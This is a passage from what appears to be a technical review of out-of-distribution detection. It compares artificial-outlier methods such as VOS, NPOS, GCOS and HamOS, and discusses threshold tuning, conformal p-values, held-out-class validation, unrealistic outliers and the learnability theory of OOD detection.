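The lead of GCOS over NCIS is weak evidence that GCOS is the better method. Karzanov and Detyniecki ran all the methods themselves. When they repeated GCOS with five random seeds, its mean AUROC on the digits was 92.9%, far below the 99.5% in the table. On MVTec it was higher, at 98.7%. The five-seed results average 91.4% across the four tasks, slightly below the 92.0% for NCIS. The mean FPR95 on the dogs was 24%, compared with 0% in the main results.

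The test sets for some methods also appear to be very small. The FPR95 values for VOS, NCIS and GCOS are all multiples of 1/65 on MVTec and of 1/20 on the dog task, which suggests that the test sets contain 65 and 20 unfamiliar images. One dog image would then change FPR95 by five points, which is the whole difference between VOS and GCOS on that task.

The paper also lists detectors that work on an ordinary network, such as plain softmax confidence. Their averages are only about 68% to 70%, but these rows do not seem comparable with the others. A detector that guesses has an AUPR (the area under the precision-recall curve) equal to the share of positive examples. On the dogs, a GCOS variant at chance level has an AUPR of 83%, which fits 100 known dogs and 20 unfamiliar ones. Softmax confidence, slightly above chance, has 14%, which fits 100 known dogs and all 856 unfamiliar ones. AUROC does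 not depend on these proportions, but it shows a discrepancy too. The energy score without artificial outliers reached 88% on the dogs and the highest class score only 58%, although with ten classes the two differ by at most 2.3 on any input (apart from the sign).

In tests on more common benchmarks, GCOS had no clear advantage over VOS. In a near-OOD test with CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, VOS had an FPR95 of 49.0% and GCOS 72.5%. On ImageNet-100, their average AUROCs were 94.1% and 94.3%. VOS also had the lower FPR95 in object detection on PASCAL VOC.

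One experiment tested the sampler separately from the loss by training with GCOS outliers and the VOS loss. On the retinas, this gave an AUROC of 80.1%, ten points more than VOS itself, so the sampler accounts for the whole improvement on that task. On the digits, the same change reduced AUROC slightly, from 94.7% to 93.2%.

### Comparison with detectors trained without artificial outliers

Li and Zhang compared feature-space samplers with strong detectors that use no artificial outliers. They fine-tuned the same pretrained networks for 20 epochs with each training method. The energy and nearest-neighbour detectors used the pretrained networks without fine-tuning, and the main ImageNet comparison omits both detectors. CIDER is a loss that makes each class compact and pushes the classes apart. The table shows the average FPR95.

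| Method | Artificial outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | no | 41.9% | 60.9% | – |
| Nearest neighbours | no | 22.9% | 57.0% | – |
| CIDER | no | 16.3% | 49.6% | 46.3% |
| VOS | yes | 42.4% | 58.6% | 46.0% |
| NPOS | yes | 14.4% | 51.4% | 50.4% |
| HamOS | yes | 10.5% | 46.7% | 44.6% |

VOS did no better than the plain energy score on CIFAR-10, and its results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 21 points). NPOS beat CIDER on CIFAR-10 but not on the two harder datasets, and on ImageNet its classification accuracy was only 69.9%, compared with 76.3% for VOS. HamOS did best on all three datasets. By default it uses CIDER's loss but also keeps the ordinary classification loss, so its improvement over CIDER is only a rough estimate of what its outliers add. That improvement was 5.8 points on CIFAR-10, 3.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on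 ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, replacing the nearest-neighbour detector with CIDER gave a larger improvement, 7.3 points, without any outliers.

Li and Zhang ran these comparisons themselves and had an interest in tuning their own competing method well. That bias would not explain why CIDER, another rival to their method, often beat VOS and NPOS. This is a reason to compare feature-space outliers with a network trained for compact classes as well as an ordinary one.

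### When feature-space sampling is worth using

The main argument for sampling features is that it takes little compute. Tao and colleagues report training times on ImageNet-100 of 30.8 minutes with NPOS and 30.0 with VOS, and neither method needs a generator or a collection of real outliers. The sampler also adapts as the classifier's features change. GCOS is slower with many classes, as its sampling step takes 0.38 seconds per batch with 100 classes and 3.8 seconds with 1,000. An epoch of ImageNet-100 has about 1,600 batches, so sampling adds ten minutes. The full ImageNet has about ten times as many batches, so sampling would add about 17 hours per epoch.

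The most serious objection is that sampling outliers in the gaps between clusters cannot teach the last layer to reject unfamiliar inputs whose features land inside a known cluster, like the dogs that overlapped with the cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues. It can help only if training also changes the earlier layers so that the dogs land somewhere else. There is some evidence that this happens. Li and Zhang measured the average angle between unfamiliar images and the known classes in feature space, and found 59 degrees for CIDER, 71 for NPOS and 79 for HamOS. But the unfamiliar images were digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, which are much easier to move away from CIFAR's animals and vehicles than a new animal would be.

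A person also cannot look at a feature vector and see that it is mislabelled or impossible, as Ilyas and colleagues could with their painted cars. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids impossible vectors by taking its negatives from real images. A convolutional network computes a feature vector for each patch of an image before averaging them. If the trained classifier gives a patch less than a 1% chance of belonging to the image's own class (10% for CIFAR-10), Ye and colleagues treat the patch as background and train the network to give it weaker features. A person can check which part of the picture produced each vector. But the vectors represent background such as branches and sky, so they should help most with unfamiliar scenes. An unknown bird on a familiar branch differs from the known birds only in the foreground,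 where this method has no negatives.

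## Setting the rejection threshold with artificial outliers

Most of the methods described so far produce an outlier score, and someone must still choose the score at which the system starts to reject. A team can train a detector on one set of artificial outliers, or on none, and then use a different set to choose the threshold. Hendrickx and colleagues note that this two-step approach can add rejection to a finished classifier. If the classifier and the rejector were trained together, changing the rejection rate may mean retraining both.

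In-distribution data are enough to control how often the system rejects genuine inputs. If the threshold lies just below the 50 highest scores of 1,000 held-out genuine inputs, the system will reject about 5% of future genuine inputs. Weka's *OneClassClassifier*, a one-class learning program, lets users set this target rate, which is 10% by default. But genuine inputs alone cannot be used to estimate how many OOD inputs would score below the threshold and be accepted. With a threshold set the same way, a detector that assigns scores at random would also reject about 5% of genuine inputs, but it would accept about 95% of OOD inputs.

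Some detectors have no useful threshold. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a detector must be able to score a new input higher than every training example. A tree that divides input space into boxes may be unable to do this, because an input far beyond the last cut falls into the same box as the outermost training examples and gets the same score. Any threshold then either accepts the remote input or rejects those training examples too.

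### Tax and Duin's tuning criterion

Tax and Duin tuned a one-class classifier called the support vector data description, which draws a flexible boundary around the genuine data. It has two settings. The width $s$ determines how closely the boundary follows small details, and $\nu$ limits the share of training examples left outside. Choosing an acceptable rejection rate, such as 5%, fixes only one of the two. To fix both, Tax and Duin draw points uniformly from a ball around the data and look for the settings that minimise

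$$\Lambda = \lambda \, \frac{\text{support vectors}}{\text{training examples}} + (1 - \lambda)\, \frac{\text{artificial outliers accepted}}{\text{artificial outliers drawn}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Support vectors are the training examples on or outside the boundary. Removing any other example would leave the boundary unchanged, so the share of support vectors estimates the rejection rate on new genuine data. In a test with handwritten threes, 11% of the training images were support vectors, and the classifier rejected 12% of the test images.

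To illustrate the criterion with a simpler classifier, suppose the data follow a standard normal distribution in the plane and the classifier accepts everything within a circle of radius $r$ around the centre. It then rejects a share $e^{-r^2/2}$ of the genuine data. If the artificial outliers come from a disc of radius $R$, it accepts a share $r^2/R^2$ of them. The table compares two candidate settings with $\lambda = 1/2$.

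| | $r = 2$ | $r = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine data rejected | 13.5% | 1.1% |
| Artificial outliers accepted, $R = 4$ | 25.0% | 56.3% |
| $\Lambda$, $R = 4$ | 19.3% | 28.7% |
| Artificial outliers accepted, $R = 8$ | 6.3% | 14.1% |
| $\Lambda$, $R = 8$ | 9.9% | 7.6% |

The tight setting is better with the smaller ball and the loose one with the larger ball. One bad measurement could cause this reversal. If the training data span a disc of radius 4 and a stray point lies 12 units from its centre, the smallest disc containing all the data has a radius of 8.

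The density-ratio identity explains the result. For a data density $p$ and a reference density $u$, $\Lambda$ is lowest when the classifier accepts exactly the points where $p/u > (1-\lambda)/\lambda$. Tuning therefore aims at a density level set, just as training on the same points would, and $\lambda$ has the role that the number of artificial outliers had there. (Tax and Duin write that for $\lambda = 1/2$ the two error shares are equal at the minimum, but this is not true in general. For $R = 4$, the best radius is 2.04, which rejects 12.5% of the genuine data and accepts 26% of the artificial outliers.)

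In their experiments on textures, the result hardly changed for $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.9. The choice of $\lambda$ mattered more for a mixture of Gaussian densities, which they tested for comparison. Equal weights gave extremely poor results, so they had to reduce $\lambda$ to 0.004. With 400 genuine patches and 100,000 artificial outliers, that value gives an error on one genuine patch the same weight as an error on one artificial outlier.

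The texture experiments also show how little we can learn about real outliers from the artificial ones. The first row of the table repeats the earlier 12-feature result, and the other two come from different pairs of textures.

| Image | Genuine texture rejected | Artificial outliers accepted | Foreign texture accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 12.5% | 48.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 9.9% | 98.9% |

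The classifier for image 3 scored better on the tuning criterion than the one for image 2, but it accepted almost all of the foreign texture. The genuine texture in image 3 consisted of straws and the foreign one of shorter straws, whose patches formed a tight cluster inside the genuine class. Shrinking the outer boundary would not have helped much, and the uniform points did not reveal the problem. The results were much better when Tax and Duin swapped the roles of the two textures.

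### The cost of measuring a small region

The share of artificial outliers that a classifier accepts is an estimate of $v$, the fraction of the ball's volume inside its boundary. If $N$ points fall independently, the number accepted has a mean of $Nv$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{Nv(1-v)}$. Dividing the second by the first gives the relative error of the estimate:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-v}{Nv}}$$

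For a relative error of 10%, $N$ must be about $100/v$ when $v$ is small. A region that fills 1% of the ball needs about 10,000 points, and one that fills a millionth needs about 100 million. Such small regions are common in high dimensions. In 20 dimensions, a boundary with half the ball's radius encloses $2^{-20}$ of the ball's volume, or roughly a millionth. Most likely, none of 100,000 points would land inside it.

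Users need this accuracy when they fix the rejection rate at, say, 5% and then look for the setting with the smallest volume. If none of 100,000 points is accepted, $v$ is probably below 0.003%, but the user can't tell a region that fills a millionth of the ball from one a hundred times smaller.

With equal weights on the two errors, drawing more points does not solve the problem, because even an exact value of one millionth adds almost nothing to $\Lambda$. As in the 160-feature test described earlier, a loose setting then tends to win. Tax and Duin's results for image 1 with 35 features show this:

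| Setting | Genuine texture rejected | Artificial outliers accepted | $\Lambda$ | Foreign texture accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the criterion | 3.0% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 40.0% |
| Best manual setting | 15.2% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 1.8% |

The manual setting had the lowest average of the two genuine errors, but a user could find it only with labelled examples of the foreign texture. Tax and Duin suggest that their method is feasible up to about 30 dimensions, but these results suggest it may already choose too loose a boundary near that limit.

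### Tuning with shifted points

Wang and colleagues avoid estimating the volume with their self-adaptive data shifting method, the boundary shift described earlier, which makes one artificial outlier from each edge point. A dataset of 400 points therefore yields at most 400 artificial outliers. If a candidate setting accepts half of 400 outliers, the accepted share has a relative error of 5%, regardless of the number of dimensions.

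In *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data*, Steinbuss and Böhm (2020) consider points this close to the boundary useful for tuning one-class classifiers, but they add that nobody knows how well the points represent outliers in general.

The length of the shift also matters. Neighbours are far apart in high dimensions, so the shift is long. For 400 points from a standard normal distribution in 20 dimensions, the shift is about 4.4, and the artificial outliers land roughly 8.7 from the centre, while 99.9% of the genuine data lie within 6.7. A spherical boundary between these two radii would accept nearly all the genuine data and reject nearly all the shifted points, yet the largest such sphere has more than 100 times the volume of the smallest. Shifting therefore does not ensure a tight boundary, although it makes the acceptance rate easy to measure.

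### Assigning probabilities outside the data

One can convert an arbitrary score into a probability that the input is unfamiliar, instead of choosing a threshold on the score itself. In *Background Check*, Perello-Nieto, Silva Filho and colleagues (2016) call the distribution of the training data the foreground and everything else the background, and compare the two at each input. *Uncertainty aware classification*, Perello-Nieto's doctoral thesis (2023), describes the method as a way to add one more probability to the output of any probabilistic classifier.

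The calculation follows the formula for a reject class. If the foreground has density $f(x)$ and the background $b(x)$, both weighted by how common they are, then

$$P(\text{background} \mid x) = \frac{b(x)}{f(x) + b(x)}$$

Here, though, the background is an explicit assumption that one can change without retraining the classifier.

Perello-Nieto and colleagues consider four relationships between foreground and background. Two simple backgrounds for the clusters at $(-2, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$ show how much this choice matters. Let $f$ be the density of the data relative to its value at the centre of a cluster. One background is constant at 0.01, and the other is $1 - f$, which is high where the data are sparse.

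| Point | $f$ | $P(\text{background})$, constant | $P(\text{background})$, $1 - f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), centre of B | 1 | 1% | 0% |
| (0.25, 0), between the clusters | 0.30 | 3% | 70% |
| (10, 0), far behind B | 10⁻¹⁴ | 100% | 100% |

Both backgrounds lead to rejection far from the data. At $(0.25, 0)$, where genuine inputs are fairly common, a 50% cut-off accepts the input under the first assumption and rejects it under the second. The 70% comes entirely from the assumed background, although it looks like a measured probability. The thesis reports that Background Check matched specially designed methods in several settings.

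Van der Schraelen, Stouthuysen and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization Oversampling for Classification Tasks*, let the user choose the class probabilities outside the data directly. They work with two classes, one of them often rare, such as fraudulent and honest payments. Their BROOD sampler places artificial points around the training data:

1. Calculate a length $h_i$ for each measurement from its standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the number of training points $n$ and the number of dimensions $d$:

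$$h_i = \left(\frac{4}{d+2}\right)^{\frac{1}{d+4}} n^{-\frac{1}{d+4}}\, \sigma_i$$

2. From each chosen training point, move out in up to 30 roughly evenly spaced directions, by a distance of four such lengths.
3. Discard new points that lie closer than this to a genuine point, or that nearly duplicate another artificial point.
4. Label each remaining point with the class of the training point it came from.

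For 1,000 training points in the plane with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, $h_i$ is 0.32 and the distance is 1.26. The formula for $h_i$ comes from density estimation, where it sets the width of the bell curve around each data point. Van der Schraelen and colleagues recommend a distance of three to seven times $h_i$, because closer points interfere with the genuine data and farther points leave the boundary irregular.

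The classifier then trains on the genuine points with the usual loss and on the artificial points with a penalty for predictions that differ from a preset target probability. If 2% of payments are fraudulent, a bank could set the target to 20% near known frauds and leave it at 2% near honest payments, whereas the confidence loss uses the same target for every artificial outlier. If the bank investigates payments in order of their predicted probability of fraud, raising the target moves unfamiliar payments up the queue, and lowering it directs investigators to patterns they already know. Van der Schraelen and colleagues report that BROOD substantially improved the detection of rare cases when investigators could check only a few.

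The 20% is a policy choice, not an estimate of the fraud rate among unfamiliar payments. The method also shares a weakness of the confidence loss, since it gives the same output for an unfamiliar payment as for an ordinary one with an actual 20% risk of fraud.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal prediction gives the rejection rate on genuine data an exact guarantee, without artificial or real outliers. It needs a calibration set of $n$ genuine examples that played no part in building the detector. If $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are their outlier scores and $s(x)$ is the score of a new input, the conformal p-value is

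$$\text{p-value}(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n + 1}$$

Suppose there are 99 calibration examples, and two of them score at least as high as the new input. The p-value is $3/100$, so a system that rejects at 5% or below would reject the input. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The system rejects the input only if its score is in the top five, which happens at most 5% of the time. This bound holds for any distribution and any detector, even one that is poor at detecting outliers.

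The 5% rejection rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples per set, the true rejection rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. With 999 examples, the standard deviation is 0.7 points. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.01 for 99 examples, so a set of that size cannot support a rejection rate of 0.5%.

**Unequal rates between classes.** If a rare class makes up 2% of the genuine data, the system could reject all of it and still meet the overall limit. One remedy is to calculate a separate p-value against the calibration examples of each class and reject an input only if every p-value is at or below 5%. A genuine input of any class then has at most a 5% chance of rejection, because the p-value for its own class must be low for it to be rejected.

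The guarantee does not cover the share of OOD inputs accepted, since it also holds for random scores. Nor does it give the proportion of rejected inputs that are OOD. If a system receives 9,900 genuine inputs and 100 OOD ones, it can reject 495 (5%) of the genuine inputs, so most rejections could be false alarms even if it rejects every OOD input. The guarantee on the rejection rate also no longer applies if genuine inputs change after calibration, for example because the hospital buys a new scanner.

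A team can use artificial outliers to estimate the missing acceptance rate without weakening the guaranteed limit on wrongly rejected genuine inputs. It can choose the detector and its settings using the outliers, then calculate the threshold on an untouched calibration set. If the outliers are unrealistic, the team may choose a poor detector, but the limit still holds.

### Holding out a known class

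A dataset with several classes already contains real examples that can stand in for novelties. The fungus images of Laroui and colleagues, for example, cover four known kinds of change. Held-out-class validation would mean training four classifiers, each on three of the kinds, setting each threshold to reject 5% of genuine images, and measuring how many images of the missing kind each classifier accepts.

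Suppose the four classifiers accept 5%, 8%, 12% and 60% of their missing class. The average is 21%, but the 60% matters more because it shows that one class is hard to distinguish from the others when it is new. If a fifth class is as different from the known ones as they are from each other, there is roughly a one in five chance that the system would accept more than 60% of it. More images per class would make each of the four numbers more precise, but would hardly reduce this uncertainty, which comes from having only four classes.

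The raw threshold does not transfer to the final classifier, since each network scores inputs on its own scale. The team should instead calculate a new threshold that gives the same rejection rate on genuine data. The final classifier is also trained on one more class than the classifiers in the test, so its features may separate novelties differently.

Held-out images have realistic backgrounds, lighting and noise, which a uniform sampler cannot provide. They would probably have exposed the problem with Tax and Duin's straws, if short straws had been a known class. But they represent only novelties of the same kind as the known classes, such as another change in a fungus, and not a broken microscope. Hendrickx and colleagues say that test data should contain examples representative of the type of rejection that matters. Artificial outliers are most useful for the kinds of failure that no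 known class resembles. A team should look at the acceptance rates for held-out classes and artificial outliers separately, because many easily rejected artificial points could hide a poor result on the held-out classes.

### Choosing a detector without labelled outliers

The same difficulty affects the choice between detectors. Lenz, Peralta and Cornelis (2022), in *Optimised One-Class Classification Performance*, found that two of the methods they compared, SVM and ALP, performed about equally well, and that choosing between them by AUROC on validation data gave the best overall result. But calculating AUROC requires labelled outliers or substitutes for them.

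Steinbuss and Böhm benchmark outlier detectors on data in which both the genuine points and the outliers are synthetic. They fit a statistical distribution to the genuine points of a real dataset, draw new genuine points from it, and then alter the distribution in a specific way to draw outliers. Some outliers lie far from all the data, some stay near a cluster but are more widely scattered than its points, and some have individually ordinary values in an unusual combination. For this last kind, the best detector was a very local version of the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours.

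That result helps a user who expects broken relationships between measurements, but it doesn't show which detector to use for outliers of an unknown kind. Real outliers vary a great deal. Steinbuss and Böhm plot a breast cancer dataset in which the malignant cases are far from the benign ones and from each other. In satellite images of trees, the diseased trees are close to each other and to the normal data.

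Because both densities are known, we can calculate how well an ideal detector would do. Suppose the genuine data are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the outliers are normal with the same centre and a standard deviation of 2. No detector can have an AUROC above $(2/\pi)\arctan 2 \approx 0.70$, because many of the outliers land among the genuine points. An AUROC of 0.69 is therefore close to the best possible on this test, though it would be very poor for outliers far from the data.

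## When artificial outliers are unrealistic

Artificial outliers can differ from real novel inputs in several ways, each of which harms the classifier differently. They may be too easy to reject, overlap with valid inputs missing from the training data, contain artifacts of the generator, or represent only some kinds of novelty.

### Outliers that are too easy

Let $s(x)$ be the score by which a classifier favours "outlier" over "real", so that $P(\text{real} \mid x) = 1/(1 + e^{s(x)})$. The cross-entropy loss on an artificial outlier is $L = -\log(1 - P(\text{real} \mid x))$, and its derivative with respect to the score is

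$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = -P(\text{real} \mid x)$$

Each training step changes the classifier in proportion to this gradient. An outlier that the classifier mistakes for real data has a weight close to 1, while one that it already rejects with 99.99% confidence has a weight of 0.0001.

For example, suppose the data lie on the left of a line, the classifier rejects everything beyond a boundary at $b = 4$, and the score is $s(x) = 2(x - b)$. An artificial outlier at $x$ then moves the boundary towards the data in proportion to the outlier's weight.

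| Position of the outlier | Weight | Outliers needed to match one at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.018 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 355 |
| 20 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9 trillion |

Real examples move the boundary the other way, and one at $x = 2$ has a weight of 0.018. If the only outlier is at 20, the boundary therefore drifts outwards until it reaches 11, halfway between the two points. The classifier then accepts a novel input at 5. (If training also changes the slope of the score, distant points have a larger effect per unit of weight. But that effect grows only in proportion to distance, while the weight shrinks exponentially.)

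The other two training targets have the same property. The gradient of the confidence loss is zero once all classes have equal probability, and the energy penalty is zero once the energy passes its margin. This fits the comparison by Steinbuss and Böhm, in which uniform samplers produced easily detected outliers and led to mediocre detectors. Karzanov and Detyniecki put an outer limit on their shell for the same reason.

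However, concentrating on difficult outliers can make a classifier worse at detecting other kinds. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained classifiers on large collections of real images or text unrelated to the task. When they gave difficult outliers more weight, the classifier got better at detecting the hardest anomalies but slightly worse at detecting noise.

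### Valid cases in apparently empty space

Suppose a laboratory trains a classifier on 10,000 blood samples from patients and 10,000 artificial outliers drawn uniformly from a box. A harmless inherited trait gives 0.5% of the patients unusual values. If each group's values spread evenly over its own part of the box, an ideal classifier learns the following:

| | Most patients | Patients with the trait |
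|---|---|---|
| Share of the box | 10% | 2% |
| Genuine samples | 9,950 | 50 |
| Artificial outliers | 1,000 | 200 |
| $P(\text{real} \mid x)$ | 91% | 20% |

The classifier rejects every patient with the trait, although 50 of them were in the training set. Its overall rejection rate is only 0.5%, so a laboratory that tolerates 5% would not notice the problem. Doubling the numbers of genuine samples and artificial outliers would not change the probabilities. Using fewer than 2,500 artificial outliers would solve the problem, because genuine samples would then outnumber them in that part of the box.

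The effect is worse when the training data are unrepresentative. Suppose 5% of the patients who will use the system have the trait, but the laboratory collected its samples at a clinic that rarely sees them. A representative training set would have contained 500 such patients, making $P(\text{real} \mid x)$ 71%. Instead, the system rejects 5% of its patients, all from one group. If the clinic had seen none of them, $P(\text{real} \mid x)$ would be zero, and reducing the number of artificial outliers would help only if none fell in that region.

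Rejection may still be safer if the classifier has too few examples to diagnose such patients reliably. But the remedy is then to collect more examples, and a system that reports these patients as belonging to no known class hides the need for them.

Li and colleagues measured a related effect in images. They trained one network normally on CIFAR-10 and another with an added confidence loss on unrelated photographs. They tested both on pictures of the same classes from two other datasets, and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and fog. Training with outliers reduced accuracy by more than 10% across these tests, and accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell significantly. All the pictures showed known classes, so the network had become worse at recognising valid inputs. This is indirect evidence about rare groups, because the experiment counted wrong labels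 instead of rejections, and corrupted images are not a rare subgroup.

Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, chose the penalty weight to keep the loss of accuracy negligible. Both teams used a weight of 0.5 for images. But Hendrycks and colleagues mostly fine-tuned already trained networks for 10 epochs, while Li and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with two outliers per real image, which may explain part of the difference. A team that measures accuracy only on images from the original source would also miss any loss of accuracy on images from other sources.

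Collections of real outliers can contain valid cases too. Hendrycks and colleagues took their outliers for CIFAR-10 from 80 Million Tiny Images and removed the pictures that also appear in CIFAR, which would leave other pictures of cats and ships among the outliers. Their code repository, *outlier exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2019), now includes a set of 300,000 images that excludes pictures belonging to CIFAR classes.

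### Marks of the generator

A classifier can reduce its loss by using any difference between genuine and generated inputs, even one unrelated to novelty. Suppose a generator leaves a faint grid in every image. A network that detects the grid can reduce $P(\text{real} \mid x)$ to 0.0001 for every artificial outlier. By the gradient formula, it then learns almost nothing more from the content of these images. A real photograph of an unfamiliar animal has no grid, so the network may accept it.

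Hendrycks and colleagues observed a similar effect when they used images distorted with noise as outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting new kinds of OOD input.

Hendrycks and colleagues had a similar problem with text. In one experiment, a model processed a text collection letter by letter, with Wikipedia passages as outliers. They converted the Wikipedia text to lower case and removed characters that did not occur in the original collection, because otherwise a single capital letter could have identified an outlier. They report that making the outliers more similar to the genuine text in this way significantly improved detection.

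### Noise, generated images and real images

Hendrycks and colleagues also compared real images with outliers from Lee and colleagues' adversarial generator. They trained a network together with the generator, then fine-tuned the same network on real images from 80 Million Tiny Images. Their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the system wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. This reverses the usual roles, so the results are not comparable with figures such as those of Bitterwolf and colleagues.

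| Training data | Measure | No outliers | Generator | Generator, then real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |

The generator raised AUROC by one or two points, and real images raised it by another eight or nine. Lee and colleagues had reported larger gains, but they tuned on samples from each OOD dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the default settings and used one network for all tests.

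Real images also reduced FPR95 without the generator, from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.3% to 14.0% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The outliers did not have to resemble the test inputs. For example, training a house-number classifier with ordinary photographs as outliers made it better at detecting emojis.

The variety of outliers mattered more than their number. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, outliers from 10 classes of CIFAR-100 gave an average AUPR of 78.5%. This rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million images made almost no difference.

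Two later findings weaken the case for real images. A comparison by Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that Tiny Images is an unusually favourable source of outliers for CIFAR-10. Generators have also improved, and Du and colleagues produced diffusion images that were competitive with real ones. They tested on real photographs, so the classifier cannot have relied only on artefacts from Stable Diffusion. Such artefacts may still make generated images less useful, since Doorenbos and colleagues found a bias towards low-level image statistics.

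### Kinds of novelty that the outliers miss

Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with only cups and skyscrapers as examples of the reject class, and tested it on the other classes of CIFAR-100. It rejected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Using only two classes of outliers is an extreme case, and the experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that more variety would help.

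But even a classifier trained on varied outliers can still miss some novelties. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on unrelated photographs, it got better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar image but not handwritten digits. They suggest that digits differ too much from natural photographs. The emojis in the earlier experiment were also unlike the training outliers, so dissimilarity alone doesn't predict which novelties a classifier will miss. Outliers can even make detection worse, as VOS did for defective industrial products.

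VOS generates feature vectors for boxes that an object detector has drawn, so it has no negatives for objects that the detector overlooks. When Ilyas and colleagues tested detectors on 557 road obstacles, one trained with VOS found 16. A detector trained only on known objects found 142 when they counted all of its detections as unfamiliar objects. Their own method, SynOE-OD, found 474 but raised 471 false alarms, compared with 17 for VOS.

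### Limits on learning from in-distribution data

These experiments do not show whether a better algorithm could work without assumptions about outliers. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies this question mathematically. In its theory, a situation consists of an in-distribution source, an OOD source and the proportion of OOD inputs at test time. The algorithm is trained only on in-distribution examples. Detection is learnable for a set of situations if, as the training set grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that its type of classifier can achieve, with the same guaranteed rate of improvement for every situation in the set.

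Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable if the set contains every possible situation. The only condition is that the type of classifier can separate acceptance from rejection in at least two different ways. Overlap between in-distribution and OOD inputs is enough to cause the failure. Suppose in-distribution inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and OOD inputs from 0.5 to 1.5. The classifier has to decide what to do between 0.5 and 1:

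| OOD share at test time | Error if it accepts the overlap | Error if it rejects the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

The training data are the same in both rows, so the algorithm cannot use them to determine which row applies. If it accepts part of the overlap, its excess errors in the two rows add up to 25 points, so at least one is 12.5 points or more, regardless of the size of the training set.

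Artificial outliers resolve this by assumption, because their number sets the share of OOD inputs and their positions set the OOD distribution. The theorem implies that we cannot tell from in-distribution data whether the assumption is right, but it doesn't imply that artificial outliers are useless.

Fang and colleagues also considered situations in which in-distribution and OOD inputs never overlap. Detection is still not learnable under three conditions:

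- For every input, at least one classifier of the chosen type rejects it.
- The type of classifier has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that such classifiers can label in every possible combination.
- There is no upper limit on the number of different inputs that such a classifier can accept.

Finite VC dimension is normally enough to make supervised learning possible, but it isn't enough for OOD detection because OOD inputs can lie anywhere outside the known data. If a classifier of limited flexibility accepts some region outside that data, there is an OOD distribution that lies entirely within that region.

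When outliers do not overlap with the known classes, detecting them with fully connected neural networks is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. With one known class, the theory also requires a set of classifiers that covers almost every possible way of accepting and rejecting these images, so the positive result has little practical value.

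A more useful positive result covers bounded inputs and finitely many possible in-distribution sources. In this setting, detection is learnable exactly when, for each source, a single classifier can be nearly optimal on both the known data and every OOD distribution under consideration. Fang and colleagues include cases where OOD images clearly differ from the known ones in content and style, which fits the better results on far-OOD inputs. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, so choosing a threshold is not the only difficulty.

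Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size must suffice for all cases, from non-uniform learnability, a weaker requirement that lets the necessary sample size vary. They show that several negative results become positive under the weaker requirement, and they give algorithms for the learnable cases. Non-uniform learnability does not help in the overlap example, since the proportion of OOD inputs cannot be learned from any amount of in-distribution data.

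### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues make a more practical criticism of detectors that use a classifier trained only on known classes. Some of these detectors measure whether an input's features are far from the training features, and others measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to assign. Neither measurement establishes whether the input came from a different distribution, and they argue that small improvements to the scores cannot fix this.

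To estimate how much information the features lack, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes. A real detector could not do this, because it would need the OOD images in advance. Even with the largest network in the study, the AUROC was more than five points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate the features better.

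Which features are useful also depends on what is novel. Keeping only the 32 feature directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD improved detection there but made it significantly worse for textures and wildlife photographs. Uncertainty scores were no more reliable. Their AUROC was only about 0.6 when separating ImageNet-OOD from the many ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several known classes.

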